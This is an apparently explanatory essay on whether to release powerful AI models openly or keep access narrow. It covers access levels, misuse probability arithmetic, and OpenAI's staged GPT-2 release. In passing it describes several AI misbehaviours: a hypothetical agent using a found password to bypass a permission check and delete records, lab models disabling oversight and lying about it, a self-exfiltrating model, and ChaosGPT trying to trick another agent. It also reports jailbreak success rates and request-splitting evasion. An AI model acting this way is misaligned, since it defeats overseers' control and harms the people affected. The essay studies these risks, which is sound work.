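# Releasing a powerful AI system to the public or keeping it with a few controllers

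## What access to an AI model means and what its controller gives up by widening it

An AI model like those behind ChatGPT or Claude is a large file of numbers called weights. Each weight gives the strength of a connection between two nodes in a network, and training adjusts the weights, using huge quantities of text and other data, until the network's outputs improve. Training a leading model from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues, 2026), a scientific assessment written by more than 100 experts. Copying the file costs almost nothing, and anyone who has it and enough computing power can run and alter the model.

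A developer with a finished model has to decide who may use it, and whether those people get the file itself or only the answers it produces. The model's controllers are the people or organizations that make this decision and can later take the model away. The controller is usually the developer, though governments have begun to get involved.

### Misuse and loss of control

Misuse is harm that a person intentionally causes with a model's help. For example, a criminal might have a model write software that locks a hospital's files, then demand a ransom. Bengio and colleagues report that criminal groups and state-associated attackers already use general-purpose AI in their operations. Developers try to prevent misuse with safeguards such as training the model to decline dangerous requests, filtering its inputs and outputs, and monitoring how people use it. A jailbreak is a way of prompting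 the model that gets past these safeguards. In tests reported in the second key update of the *International AI Safety Report* (2025), sophisticated attackers succeeded about half the time when they had ten attempts.

People can lose control of an AI system without anyone intending harm. Suppose a company asks an agent (a model that carries out long tasks with tools and little human direction) to make its website faster. The agent runs into a permission check, finds an administrator's password in a stray file, logs in with it and deletes the customer records that were slowing the site down, all without authorisation. Bengio and colleagues describe similar behaviour on a smaller scale in the laboratory, where models told to reach a goal "at all costs" disabled simulated oversight mechanisms and made false statements about having done so when confronted.

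Writers disagree about how severe a failure must be to count as loss of control. Bengio and colleagues reserve the term for systems that operate outside anyone's control, where regaining control is extremely difficult or impossible. They judged that current systems lacked the abilities this would require, though their evidence stops before December 2025. *Signals in the Noise* (2026), a study of how to detect loss of control from public sources, treats it as a matter of degree and uses three bands from the research organisation Apollo Research. A "deviation", such as the case of the agent with the stolen password, causes harm short of national-level consequences. "Bounded" loss of control does severe damage that people can contain only with difficulty, and "strict" loss of control is permanent.

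The wider sense is more useful for questions about access because there are no cases of permanent catastrophe to learn from. It covers harmful action by an AI system that its operators did not authorise and may be unable to stop. The two risks also overlap slightly, since a person could deliberately remove a system from human control, out of malice or from a belief that humans should have less control over AI.

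### Four levels of access

In *The Gradient of Generative AI Release*, Solaiman (2023) placed generative systems that developers had publicised between 2018 and 2022 on a six-level scale, which later work builds on: fully closed, gradual or staged release, hosted access through an app or website, access through a programming interface (an API, which lets other software send the model requests), downloadable, and fully open. More open release lets outsiders study and audit a system more thoroughly but makes its risks harder for the developer to control, while more closed release concentrates power in the few firms rich enough to build such systems. Bengio and colleagues use a seven-level scale, in which one level is for customers who may fine-tune a hosted model, that is, train it further for their own needs.

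Four levels of access are enough to compare what a controller can still do once somebody has access. This section leaves out staged release because it is a schedule for widening access, in which the developer checks for harm between steps. It also treats Solaiman's "downloadable" and "fully open" as one level because nobody can recall the model in either case, though the two differ in matters such as the training data.

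The narrowest form of access is internal use, where only the developer's own staff and systems run the model. The public may not know that it exists. In principle the developer keeps every power: it can log each session, block a request, retrain the model or switch it off. Outsiders can't easily check how well it uses those powers. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), developers now use AI systems to automate major parts of safety and oversight internally. Another model may therefore be doing the monitoring, and the paper lists verifying that these supervising systems are themselves trustworthy as a research priority.

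Under vetted access, the controller also admits named organisations or people it has checked. Anthropic's product page *Claude Mythos 5.2* describes a current version of this for a model with strong cybersecurity and biology skills. Cyberdefenders and life scientists apply through verification programmes, pay by the quantity of text processed, and by default accept that Anthropic keeps their data for 30 days for safety monitoring. The public gets the same underlying model under the name Claude Fable 5.2, with safeguards that block or limit it in risky areas. For vetted users, the check replaces some of those safeguards. Vetting does not always bring closer monitoring, since some cybersecurity customers who already had an agreement that Anthropic retains none of their data may keep that agreement for now.

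A controller could also send the weights to vetted users. Solaiman considered this an unreliable way to restrict access, because recipients can pass the file on and the developer cannot fully monitor whether they do.

Hosted public access lets anyone use the model through the developer's servers, though the developer may restrict access by age or country. The developer also keeps control over how the model is used. Filters can inspect a user's text before it reaches the model and the answer before it reaches the user. Because each user has an account, the developer can slow or block that person's access. Everyone uses the same service, so a fix to the model reaches all users at once. Some researchers call this kind of controlled access "structured access".

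Control over a hosted model has weak points, including jailbreaks. Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues (2025) add in *Beyond Release* that customers who fine-tune a hosted model can override its safety training, even unintentionally, and that a heavily used service is expensive to supervise. The controller can withdraw access, though not always selectively. On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department informed Anthropic that it needed a licence to export two of its models to any foreign person. Anthropic could not verify each user's nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for all customers worldwide, as Khawam (2026) recounts in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*.

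When a developer releases a model's weights, users can run the model on their own or rented machines, where the developer's filters, logs and account bans don't apply. The model keeps its trained tendency to decline certain requests, but a user with some skill can remove it by fine-tuning. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) points out that the altered copy can then spread to many people who could not have made it themselves. It also notes that fine-tuning on common, benign data can accidentally erode the safety training.

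If someone finds a fault in an open model, the developer can publish a corrected version but cannot make anyone install it. Hosting sites can delete the file, which Bengio and colleagues consider a significant barrier to casual malicious users, but copies already downloaded remain. A developer that keeps a model closed can still open it later, whereas opening it is irreversible.

The developer of an open model has to exercise any control it wants over the model before publishing it. One method is to remove dangerous material from the training data, so that a tamperer has less to recover. Bengio and colleagues cite research in which this resisted malicious fine-tuning ten times more effectively than defences added after training, though it may weaken some useful abilities. Tse and colleagues argue that developers should also treat a given result on a dangerous-capability test as more serious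 for an open model than for a hosted one, where later safeguards reduce some of the risk.

| Level | Who can use the model | Can the controller see its use? | Can it refuse a request? | Can it repair a fault? | Can it withdraw the model? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Internal use | The developer's staff and systems | Yes, if it looks | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Vetted access, on the developer's servers | Organisations or persons who pass a check | Mostly; some agreements limit what it keeps | Yes, though it may choose to allow more | Yes | Yes, customer by customer |
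| Hosted public access | Almost anyone | Yes, as far as its monitoring reaches | Yes, except where a jailbreak works | Yes, for everyone at once | Yes |
| Open weights | Anyone with the file and the means to run it | No | Only through training that users can undo | Only for those who install the update | No |

### Price, hardware and skill

The table describes what people are allowed to do with a model, but what they can do also depends on their means. *Beyond Release*, by Solaiman and colleagues, separates the release of a model from access to it and divides access into three parts. "Resourcing" covers money and hardware, "technical usability" covers the skill a person needs and the interfaces that reduce the skill required, and "utility" covers whether the model is useful to that person, for instance in their language.

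Their figures for early 2025 show that a model anyone can download may still be too expensive for most people to run. Llama 3.1 405B, an open-weight model from Meta, needs at least eight Nvidia H100 chips to run at reduced numerical precision, and twelve at its original precision with the longest inputs it accepts. At about $25,000 a chip, that comes to between $200,000 and $300,000, before servers and electricity. DeepSeek v3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, needs eight of the larger H200 chips, which cost about $256,000. DeepSeek also offered the model through its own servers, at $1.10 for a million tokens (fragments of words) of output. The price of the eight chips would have bought roughly 230 billion tokens, so for nearly everyone the hosted version was the accessible one.

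This matters for misuse because it affects who can use each level of access. Using a chat window takes no special hardware or expertise, and Solaiman and colleagues mention cases in which people consulted popular chat services in connection with terrorist attacks. Running and retraining the largest open models takes serious computing power and expertise, so Tse and colleagues conclude that the added danger from open frontier models comes mainly from well-resourced actors.

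Relying on that barrier for long would be unwise, though. People can rent chips instead of buying them. They can also pay a company that hosts open models, and look for another if they dislike its rules. And developers can distill a model, which means training a smaller model on its outputs. Distilled versions of DeepSeek's R1 already performed fairly well in early 2025, and the smaller ones ran on a personal computer.

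### What changes when access widens

A controller who widens access to a model changes how many people can use it, how varied their aims are, how strong its safeguards are and whether it can be recalled. These do not all change together. Moving from vetted to hosted public access multiplies the users and usually tightens the safeguards. Releasing the weights of a hosted model may add few users at first, because the hardware is expensive, but it weakens the safeguards and makes recall impossible. Anyone studying harm that follows a release therefore has to determine which of these changes caused it.

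The additional people who gain access are also mostly a benefit. Solaiman and colleagues observe that as access widens, the number of people who benefit grows along with the number who may do harm. With open weights, researchers can examine a model's inner workings, hospitals can keep patients' data on their own premises, and speakers of languages that large companies neglect can adapt a model to their needs. A fair test of a release therefore measures its marginal risk, which is the risk it adds to what people can already do without it. Bengio and colleagues warn that this is hard to estimate, and that a series of releases can add up to a large risk even if each one adds an acceptably small amount.

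Two questions need evidence from actual releases. One is whether narrow access lowers each of the two risks. There is reason to expect it to lower the risk of misuse, since each additional user makes it more likely that someone with the model means harm.

The case is much less clear for loss of control. Tse and colleagues leave it out of their framework because, they say, there is no substantial evidence that open weights make it worse than proprietary release does. Z.AI, which co-wrote the framework, publishes open models itself, and a lack of evidence on such a new question is weak reassurance. Still, the point is worth taking seriously. Bengio and colleagues say the danger of a setting depends on how critical the systems the AI touches are, what resources it can reach and what it has permission to do, and they do not list the number of users. An agent that its developer runs internally,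 with cloud accounts and a way to reach its own weights, may have more opportunity to do damage than a million copies answering customers' questions. But wide access also means many more settings, some operators much less careful than others, and nobody able to switch off all the copies.

A controller who wants to keep access narrow may not be able to. In 2022 Stability AI first offered its image generator Stable Diffusion as a hosted model, planning to release the weights later, but they leaked after 12 days. Weights could also be stolen. Bengio and colleagues knew of no confirmed public case as of December 2025, but they cite research suggesting that AI data centres may be unable to withstand the most capable attackers. Even if a model's weights stay secure, open-weight models may soon match it. Bengio and colleagues estimated that the best open-weight models trailed the best closed ones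 by less than a year on prominent benchmarks.

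## How the number of people with access changes the chance of disaster

Suppose N people have access to a model and each has the same small chance, p, of causing a disaster with it in a given year. Each person gets through the year without causing one with chance 1 − p. If they act independently, the chance that all of them do so is 1 − p multiplied by itself N times. The chance that at least one person causes a disaster is whatever remains:

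chance of disaster in a year = 1 − (1 − p)^N

Suppose each person with access has a one-in-a-million chance of causing a disaster in a given year. Nobody has measured the real figure, and this one is chosen to keep the arithmetic easy. The chance of a disaster in a year is then about 0.005% with 50 people, 1% with 10,000 people, and 63% with a million people. While the total chance is small, it is roughly the number of people multiplied by each person's chance, so doubling the users doubles the risk. The growth slows only once a disaster is already likely. Adding years has the same effect as adding people, so if 10,000 people keep their access for 70 years, the chance of a disaster in that time is about 50%.

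### Trying and succeeding

For misuse, p is the chance that a person tries to cause a disaster multiplied by the chance that the attempt succeeds. A p of one in a million could mean that one user in 10,000 tries each year and one attempt in 100 succeeds. Vetting mainly lowers the first chance, by keeping out people who are likely to try, while safeguards mainly lower the second. If safeguards make success a hundred times less likely, p falls to one in 100 million, and the developer can give access to a hundred times as many people at the same overall risk.

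| People with access | Chance of disaster in a year, p = 1 in a million | The same, after safeguards cut success a hundredfold |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.005% | 0.00005% |
| 10,000 | 1% | 0.01% |
| 1,000,000 | 63% | 1% |
| 100,000,000 | Almost 100% | 63% |

A hundredfold cut is hard to achieve because people can try more than once. In the *International AI Safety Report*, attackers who had ten attempts succeeded about half the time. If those attempts were independent, each had about a 7% chance of success, so safeguards that blocked about 93% of attempts stopped only about half of the attackers. People can also avoid making requests that look dangerous. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes an Iranian user who was building spying software. Claude refused nine out of ten of his openly malicious requests, but the safeguards worked less consistently when he split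 the job into small pieces across several sessions.

An attacker who gets an answer from the model still has to build something and use it. A developer that monitors its service may notice and cut off the attacker's access before the attack is complete, but it cannot do this if the attacker is using open weights.

### Fifty insiders against ten thousand customers

The formula assumes that everyone has the same probability p of causing a disaster, which is unrealistic. If 50 insiders use a model without safeguards, and each has a one-in-a-thousand chance of causing a disaster in a year, their combined risk is 4.9% a year. If 10,000 customers use it with safeguards, and each has a one-in-a-million chance, their combined risk is 1%. It would take about 50,000 such customers to match the insiders' risk.

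One in a thousand is a high value of p for employees who have passed a background check, and there is no more evidence for it than for one in a million. But insiders have advantages that customers lack, which may include access to the full model, plenty of computing power and knowledge of how the monitoring works. Some may be tempted to use these advantages to gain power. When p differs from person to person, the overall risk (while it is small) depends on the sum of everyone's p, and a few people can account for most of that sum. A controller who reduces the number of users but also removes the safeguards could therefore increase the risk.

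### When one cause affects everyone

The formula also assumes that people act independently, but one person's actions can affect what others do. A jailbreak that one person publishes works for everyone until the developer fixes it, and a spectacular attack can prompt other people to attempt their own.

Suppose that in 99 years out of 100 the safeguards hold and no user can do serious harm. In the remaining year a jailbreak becomes public, and each user has a one-in-10,000 chance of causing a disaster. Each user's average yearly chance of causing a disaster, p, is still one in a million. With 50 users, the yearly chance of at least one disaster is still about 0.005%. With 10,000 users it is 0.6%, and with a million it is 1%, far below the 63% calculated for independent risks.

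This is less comforting than it looks, because the average number of disasters hasn't changed. They all happen in the bad year, when a million users would cause about 100 of them. If risk is concentrated like this, how fast a controller can remove the common cause matters a lot, which is another reason to prefer hosting to open weights.

### When the danger is the model itself

The chance of losing control of an AI system may not depend on how many people have access to it. Suppose there is a 5% chance that training has left a model with a tendency to copy itself to outside computers, and that a model with this flaw would succeed within a week wherever it ran. The chance of an escape is then about 5% whether the model has 50 users or a million. Restricting access helps only if the few places where the model runs are harder to escape from, though it may also give people time to find the flaw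 if they are looking for it.

A milder flaw might show up in only one task in a million. The relevant N is then the number of tasks, or of running copies, which the number of people predicts poorly. Fifty engineers who each give agents 1,000 tasks in a year generate 50,000 tasks, as do 10,000 customers who each give them five. Either way, the chance of at least one escape is 4.9%. The engineers' tasks may well be riskier because of the permissions internal agents can have, and an escape could happen before the model has any customers. The calculation also assumes that copies fail independently, but they share the same weights and will tend to fail in the same circumstances.

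### Well-meaning people who misjudge

Well-meaning people can cause a disaster. In *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) consider groups in which every member wants what is best for everyone and any member can act without the others' consent. One of their examples is Thomas Austin, who had a dozen or two rabbits brought to Australia in 1859 to hunt and to remind him of home. Many other people could have introduced rabbits but had not. The rabbits multiplied and devastated large areas of farmland.

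Bostrom and colleagues use a simple model to explain what they call the unilateralist's curse. An initiative has a true value, which is negative if it would do more harm than good. Nobody knows this value, so each person estimates it with a random error and acts if the estimate is above zero. If the true value is −1 and the errors are independent and normally distributed with mean zero and standard deviation 1, each person has a 16% chance of an error above +1, which would lead them to act by mistake. The chance that at least one person acts is 58% with five people and 97% with twenty. The estimates are still correct on average, but the most optimistic person determines whether the initiative goes ahead.

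The curse is strongest for moderately bad ideas. If the true value were −3 and the errors were the same, each person would have only about a 0.1% chance of acting, and the chance that anyone in a group of twenty would act would be less than 3%.

In AI, the unilateralist's curse applies most directly to developers. If five of them hold equally dangerous models and each decides in good faith whether to publish the weights, the least worried developer determines whether such a model becomes public. The curse also applies to well-intentioned users, such as someone who strips the safeguards from an open model and shares the modified version because they think the benefits to research justify it.

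Rational people would allow for the effect. Bostrom and colleagues borrow the reasoning from auctions, where a sensible bidder offers less than their own estimate because winning means that everyone else thought the item was worth less. Likewise, one person's decision to act makes a difference only if nobody else acts. In that case, everyone else has judged the initiative to be harmful, and the person should take that as evidence against their own opinion. In the paper's example, where good and bad initiatives are equally common, four people should each act only if their estimate is above 1. If the true value is −1, this lowers the chance of a mistake from 50% to 9%. It would stop few good initiatives, since one with a true value of +1 would still go ahead 94% of the time, compared with almost always before.

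This calculation requires everyone to know roughly how many others are in the same position and to reason in the same way. Bostrom and colleagues think this is often too much to ask of real people, so they suggest simpler rules, such as a majority vote among those able to act. With five people and a true value of −1, a vote would give the wrong answer about 3% of the time. Even letting the tallest person decide would bring the risk back down to 16%.

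Bostrom and colleagues also admit that history doesn't clearly favour conformity. Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers, which revealed how hopeless the American military position in Vietnam was, although most colleagues with the same clearance would presumably have voted against the leak. An essay called *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good* emphasizes this admission. Bostrom and colleagues reply that successful mavericks may just be easier to remember, and that mavericks may have been needed in the past to offset excessive deference to authority. This is a fair defence of the mathematics, but it doesn't settle whether today's AI developers are too bold or too cautious.

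None of these remedies works on a person who wants to do harm. A well-meaning user who notices that nobody else has acted may conclude that they have missed something, but someone planning a massacre already knows that other people consider it harmful and won't respect the result of a vote.

### The few who would destroy if they could

In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, Bostrom (2019) considers what happens when people willing to cause mass destruction get the means. Building an atomic bomb takes several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are very hard to produce. Suppose that physicists in the 1930s had discovered that a battery, some metal and two sheets of glass were enough. Governments could not have kept the secret for long or removed all the glass and metal from the world. Sooner or later, Bostrom argues, people would have destroyed many cities out of hatred,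 for ransom, or just to see what would happen.

Bostrom hypothesizes that if technology keeps developing, it will at some point make the devastation of civilization extremely likely unless the world changes how it governs itself. By devastation he means harm at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in global economic output that lasts over a decade. The change in governance would involve much stronger policing within countries and much stronger cooperation between them. Bostrom leaves open whether the hypothesis is true, though he thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false.

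Bostrom calls the people who would destroy civilization even at great cost to themselves the "apocalyptic residual", and finds it plausible that more than one person in a million would belong to this group whatever the punishment. In a world of eight billion, that is more than 8,000 people. The figure is a guess for which Bostrom offers no data, but the argument doesn't depend on its precision. If a weapon is so easy to make that an attempt is almost certain to succeed, even a much smaller fraction of the world's population would be too many.

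The same reasoning suggests that improving people's motives would help little once a destructive technology is widely available. Bostrom estimates that halving the residual, the people who would use the technology for mass destruction, would reduce this type of risk by only 5% to 10%. Nobody knows whether it would take one attacker or many thousands to devastate civilization with a new technology, so he treats each power of ten in a wide range as equally likely. Halving the number of attackers covers only 0.3 of a power of ten, so it would prevent the devastation in about a tenth of cases if the range spans three powers of ten, and in about a twentieth if it spans six.

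Screening can help more while few people have access. Bostrom gives the example of a dangerous biological technique that at first only specialists in certain laboratories can use. Screening applicants for those jobs could noticeably reduce the risk for the first few years and give everyone else time to prepare for the technique to spread. This is a good argument for vetted access to AI, as long as someone uses the time to prepare.

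The economist Robin Hanson is not convinced that small groups are becoming able to do more damage. In his blog post *Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, he says he has yet to see a data series showing such a trend, whether with guns, germs or computer hacking. He also worries that policies designed around unlikely extremes turn out badly in ordinary cases.

### How long a civilization would last

Sotos (2017), in *Biotechnology and the lifetime of technical civilizations*, puts numbers on the danger. Sotos, a physician, wanted to know why astronomers have found no signs of other civilizations, and suspected that biotechnology destroys them. His model is the formula with time added. If E is the number of people or groups able to end civilization, and P is the yearly chance that each one does so, then the chance that civilization survives for y years is

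(1 − P)^(E × y)

The median survival time of civilization is about 0.7 / (E × P) years, where E is the number of actors able to destroy it and P is the chance that each one does so in a given year. Sotos counts two such actors for nuclear weapons, the leaders of the United States and Russia. With two actors, P must be no higher than 0.035% for civilization to have an even chance of lasting 1,000 years. With a million actors, P would have to be below one in a billion for the median to reach 700 years.

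To estimate how large E might become, Sotos searched a medical research database for people who had published papers on genetic techniques. He found more than 1.5 million over eight years, almost 180,000 of whom had written five or more papers. He concedes that far fewer people engineer organisms. But if a few new inventions raised E to 10,000, and P were one in ten million, civilization would run a 1% risk of ending within about ten years, a short time to develop vaccines and treatments. If E grew by 1% a year, a median survival time of 600 years would shrink to 190.

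These results are only as reliable as the values used for P, and Sotos has no measurements of it. He also assumes that every attempt to end civilization works the first time and that people learn nothing from near misses. His strict definition of E is the most useful part for AI, because it counts only people with the "full stack", meaning that they can make or obtain the weapon and also deliver it. Most users of an AI model will never have the full stack, however helpful the model is, and a few experts may have it already. A release therefore adds to E only the people who lack nothing except what the model provides.

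A release can also reduce E. Sotos treats E as a balance between attack and defence, so a vaccine or software repair that defeats a whole class of attacks removes people from the count. Going from 50 users to 10,000 multiplies N by 200, but if the additional users include defenders who make attacks 200 times less likely to succeed, the risk is unchanged. That is a demanding standard, but not an absurd one for software flaws that a defender can find and fix once for everybody.

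### Evidence on how often people try

In April 2023 somebody asked ChaosGPT, an AI agent, to destroy humanity. ChaosGPT was a modified version of Auto-GPT, an open-source program that lets a language model set itself tasks and search the web. According to The Decoder's *ChaosGPT is the first public attempt to destroy humanity with AI*, it used OpenAI's GPT-3.5 through the company's official API, so its user didn't need the model's weights or special permission. Vice's *Someone Asked an Autonomous AI to ‘Destroy Humanity’* (2023) reports that ChaosGPT looked up the most destructive weapons, settled on the Tsar Bomba, a Soviet hydrogen bomb, and tried to recruit a second AI agent. When that agent replied that it was focused only on peace, ChaosGPT tried and failed to trick it into ignoring its programming. ChaosGPT also posted two tweets to an account with 19 followers, and had no other effect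 on the world.

The user who told ChaosGPT to destroy humanity may have been joking, but a more capable agent could have caused a disaster whether or not the user was serious. Its failure is evidence about the abilities of GPT-3.5, but very little evidence about those of later models. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo and Al-Qaeda are better evidence that some people sincerely want mass destruction. Bostrom points out that both groups sought nuclear and biological weapons.

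Developers publish some figures on ordinary misuse. Anthropic analysed 832 accounts that it had banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. The law firm Mishcon de Reya, in *Anthropic’s first year of AI Threat Intelligence rewrites the attacker risk model* (2026), reports that 67.3% of them had used AI for offensive tools such as malware. Dividing 832 by the number of users does not give a reliable estimate of p. The result would be one in 12,000 with ten million accounts and one in 120,000 with 100 million.

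But neither number would mean much. The 832 are only the banned accounts for which Anthropic had enough detail to study the attackers' methods, and nobody can count the attackers it failed to detect. Accounts also don't match people one to one. Anthropic's September 2026 report describes two Iranian units that ran 16 accounts between them, and criminals who spent about three weeks attacking other organizations with an AI access key stolen from one of their victims. Most importantly, these people wanted money, secrets or political control and showed no wish to end civilization, so we can learn almost nothing from them about how often people would attempt mass murder.

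The misuse reports contain some evidence about the chance of success. In November 2025 Anthropic reported that a suspected state-sponsored group had used Claude to carry out largely autonomous espionage. The certification company AI CERTs says Claude performed up to 90% of the tactical steps, but notes that some researchers urge caution because there has been little independent confirmation. Ten months later Anthropic wrote that every class of attacker it investigated, including lone individuals, had begun working this way, and that freely downloadable programs now reproduce much of the method. At least in hacking, skills that used to require a team are reaching more people. If that is right, p is rising for many users at once, and Hanson's missing data series may be starting to appear.

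The report covers the most notable cases Anthropic found between December 2025 and August 2026, which Anthropic warns aren't typical. Only one, a case of illicit distillation, involved Anthropic's strongest models, the Fable and Mythos classes. Anthropic credits these models' safeguards for the absence of malicious cyber activity with them. Another reason may be that fewer people had used these models, or that those who misused them hid it better.

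The absence of a catastrophe so far is only partly reassuring. Suppose that 100 million people use a model for a year without a catastrophe. By the usual 5% standard in statistics, this rules out values of p above about three in 100 million. If p were exactly that value, a second year with the same users would have a 95% chance of at least one catastrophe. Ten years without a catastrophe would lower the chance for the following year to 26%. That figure assumes that the model, its safeguards and its users stay the same, but developers replace their models every few months.

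## GPT-2 and GPT-3, released in stages and then through a server

On 14 February 2019 OpenAI announced a language model called GPT-2 and said that it would not publish the full version, for fear of misuse. *Free as in Speech, or Free as in Beer?*, an essay on open-source AI, describes open release as having been the norm for years, even among larger firms. OpenAI released GPT-2 in four stages over nine months. For GPT-3, in 2020, it kept the weights private and let people use the model through its servers.

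GPT-2 and GPT-3 are weak by today's standards, but developers still use versions of both release methods, for instance with Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-6 Astra. The GPT-2 release is also unusually well documented because OpenAI published its findings along the way.

### Four sizes in nine months

OpenAI trained GPT-2 to predict the next word in text from 8 million web pages. Given the opening of a news story, the model would write the rest. OpenAI reported in *Better language models and their implications* (2019) that the text could stay coherent for a page or more, though the model also repeated itself, changed subject abruptly and sometimes described fires burning under water. About half of its attempts were reasonable on familiar topics such as Brexit, but it could do badly on technical subjects.

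OpenAI feared that people would use GPT-2 to write misleading news articles, impersonate others online, fill social media with abusive or fake posts, and automate spam and phishing (messages that trick people into giving away passwords or money). These are all forms of misuse. Loss of control was not a concern because GPT-2 only produced text.

The company admitted that other researchers could build the same kind of model. It hoped that withholding its own would limit how many did so at first and give people more time to discuss the implications. It also said it was not sure the decision was right.

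| Date in 2019 | Size of the model published | What else OpenAI did |
|---|---|---|
| 14 February | 124 million weights | Described the full model in a paper, but kept its weights, training data and training code |
| May | 355 million | Gave the two larger models to selected partners and published samples of text from all four |
| 20 August | 774 million | Reported on the first six months and published a standard legal agreement for sharing models |
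| 5 November | 1.5 billion (the full model) | Published a program for detecting GPT-2's text |

OpenAI had no release schedule in February, when it promised only to discuss its strategy again in six months. It adopted the term "staged release" in May. In deciding whether to release the 355-million-parameter model, it considered how easily people could get coherent text from each model size, whether others would soon publish something similar, what uses it had seen, and how much demand there was for good uses. It concluded that many groups could already train a model about as capable.

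OpenAI published weights at each stage, so if it had discovered a wave of GPT-2 spam in September, it could have withheld the full model but not recalled the 774-million-parameter one.

### What OpenAI found between the steps

Four universities and research centres studied the models for OpenAI between releases. Researchers at Cornell tested whether people found news articles credible, and OpenAI reported in August that 72% of one group found GPT-2's articles credible, compared with 83% for real *New York Times* articles. A person had picked the best of GPT-2's attempts, as a propagandist would, so the 72% reflects human selection as well as the model's writing.

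Cornell also compared the credibility of text from different sizes of the model. OpenAI reported in November that, on a ten-point scale, the 355-million-parameter model scored 6.07, the 774-million-parameter model 6.72 and the full model 6.91. OpenAI cited the small increase between the two largest models as a reason to release the full model.

This evidence was weaker than it looked. According to the methods appendix of *All the News that's Fit to Fabricate* (2020), the experiments used a single *New York Times* story about North Korea and surveyed people about the three model sizes on different dates. The first stage had 125 people for each version of the story. If individual scores typically varied by about two points, groups of that size would often differ by 0.19 by chance. The full model's stories might have been no more credible than those from the 774-million-parameter model, or noticeably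 more credible.

Another problem is that a developer that compares each model only to the one before can always say the next one adds little, as long as the steps are small enough. The full model scored 0.84 points above the model released in May, but OpenAI never had to justify that whole increase at once.

Detection was the other main subject of research. OpenAI said in August that a detector would probably need to be 99.9% to 99.99% accurate in real use, while existing methods reached the low to mid-90s. In November it published a detector that caught about 95% of the full model's text. To see why that falls short, suppose a website checks a million posts, 10,000 of them machine-written, and the detector is wrong about 5% of posts of either kind. It will catch 9,500 machine-written posts but also flag 49,500 written by people, so people will have written about five in six of the posts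 it flags. With 99.9% accuracy, it would flag 9,990 machine-written posts and only 990 human ones.

OpenAI said it published the full model partly to make machine-written text easier to detect. *Defending Against Neural Fake News*, by Zellers, Holtzman and colleagues, gives evidence for this view from Grover, a GPT-2-style generator of fake news that they built. The best existing detectors told Grover's articles from human ones with 73% accuracy, while a detector built from Grover reached 92%. The researchers concluded that publishing strong generators helps defenders. Publication can also help attackers, because people who have a detector can practise getting past it, as OpenAI acknowledged about its own.

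The most worrying study came from the Middlebury Institute's centre on terrorism and extremism. Its researchers fine-tuned GPT-2 models on four ideologies (white supremacy, Marxism, jihadist Islamism and anarchism) and used them to generate synthetic propaganda for each. This showed that extremists could do the same, but not that they wanted to or that the propaganda would persuade anyone.

OpenAI said in November that it had seen "no strong evidence" of misuse. It had found people discussing the use of GPT-2 for spam and phishing, but no code, instructions or actual cases. It added that it could not know about every threat.

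### The other groups that built it

By August, OpenAI had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2. This created the situation Bostrom and colleagues call the unilateralist's curse, in which the least worried member of a group decides for everyone.

Several other developers were cautious. Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and the team behind Grover adopted staged releases similar to OpenAI's. Connor Leahy trained a model of GPT-2's full size in about a week and then decided not to publish it. In *Addendum*, a follow-up to his announcement, he reported that his model was much worse than the original. On a test of predicting the next word of a long passage, its uncertainty score was 109, compared with 8.6 for GPT-2 (lower is better).

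Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, two graduate students at Brown University, were less worried. Later in August they published the weights of a full-size replica, more than two months before OpenAI released the original. In *OpenGPT-2*, they and their colleagues said that OpenAI's strategy relied on GPT-2 being difficult to replicate, and that they wanted others to be able to build on their model. OpenAI had kept its training data private, so the students assembled a substitute called OpenWebText. Brown University's *Four years later, AI language dataset created by Brown graduate students* (2023) put the dataset's downloads at close to 500,000 a month.

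AVID (2023), a database of AI vulnerabilities, cites the replication as proof that a skilled attacker with enough computing power could have had GPT-2 before defenders were ready. This is correct, but Leahy's experience suggests that the skill mattered, because he used at least as much hardware as OpenAI had and still ended up with a model he thought less dangerous than the smallest GPT-2.

Zellers later published the full Grover model. In *Why We Released Grover* (2019), he sketched a system for making such decisions collectively, in which researchers would study the code of a smaller model and then vote on whether to publish the larger one. Bostrom and colleagues had recommended much the same approach. Anyone could have ignored the vote, however, and Zellers admitted that his sketch had unresolved problems.

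### Critics and defenders

Many of the complaints were about hype. *OpenAI Trains Language Model, Mass Hysteria Ensues* (2019) mocked both OpenAI's "puffy press release" and the reaction to it. The Next Web's *Who's afraid of OpenAI's big bad text generator* explained that reports of an AI too dangerous to release all appeared together because OpenAI had briefed selected journalists on condition that they hold their stories until an agreed time. It said the headlines should have announced an improved text generator. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell also found the "too dangerous" headline overwrought, though she called GPT-2's writing astoundingly humanlike.

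Hugh Zhang, an editor at the online magazine The Gradient, made a fuller case for releasing the model in *OpenAI: Please Open Source Your Language Model* (2019). He separated destructive technologies, such as engineered viruses, from deceptive ones, such as faked photographs. He argued that restricting access is the only protection against destructive technologies, but that publicity is the best defence against deceptive ones because they lose most of their power once people know about them. Stalin could deceive people by erasing his enemies from photographs because few knew that photographs could be altered, whereas everyone now knows about Photoshop.

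Zhang also argued that secrecy would force researchers to rebuild earlier work instead of starting from it, and would prevent anyone from checking a laboratory's claims. Other laboratories, he added, might follow OpenAI's example and end a culture of openness that had served the field well. He doubted that GPT-2 was dangerous, pointing out that in the story OpenAI showcased, about English-speaking unicorns, the animals have a single horn in one sentence and four in the next.

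Eric Zelikman, a Stanford student, replied in the same magazine with *OpenAI Shouldn't Release Their Full Language Model* (2019). His main worry was astroturfing, or faking popular support. During an American dispute over internet regulation, somebody had flooded the regulator with comments whose nearly identical wording showed they were fake. A model like GPT-2 could easily word each one differently. He argued that knowing such text exists doesn't help readers much, because people can manage while distrusting photographs, but they rely on written and spoken language to tell each other almost everything.

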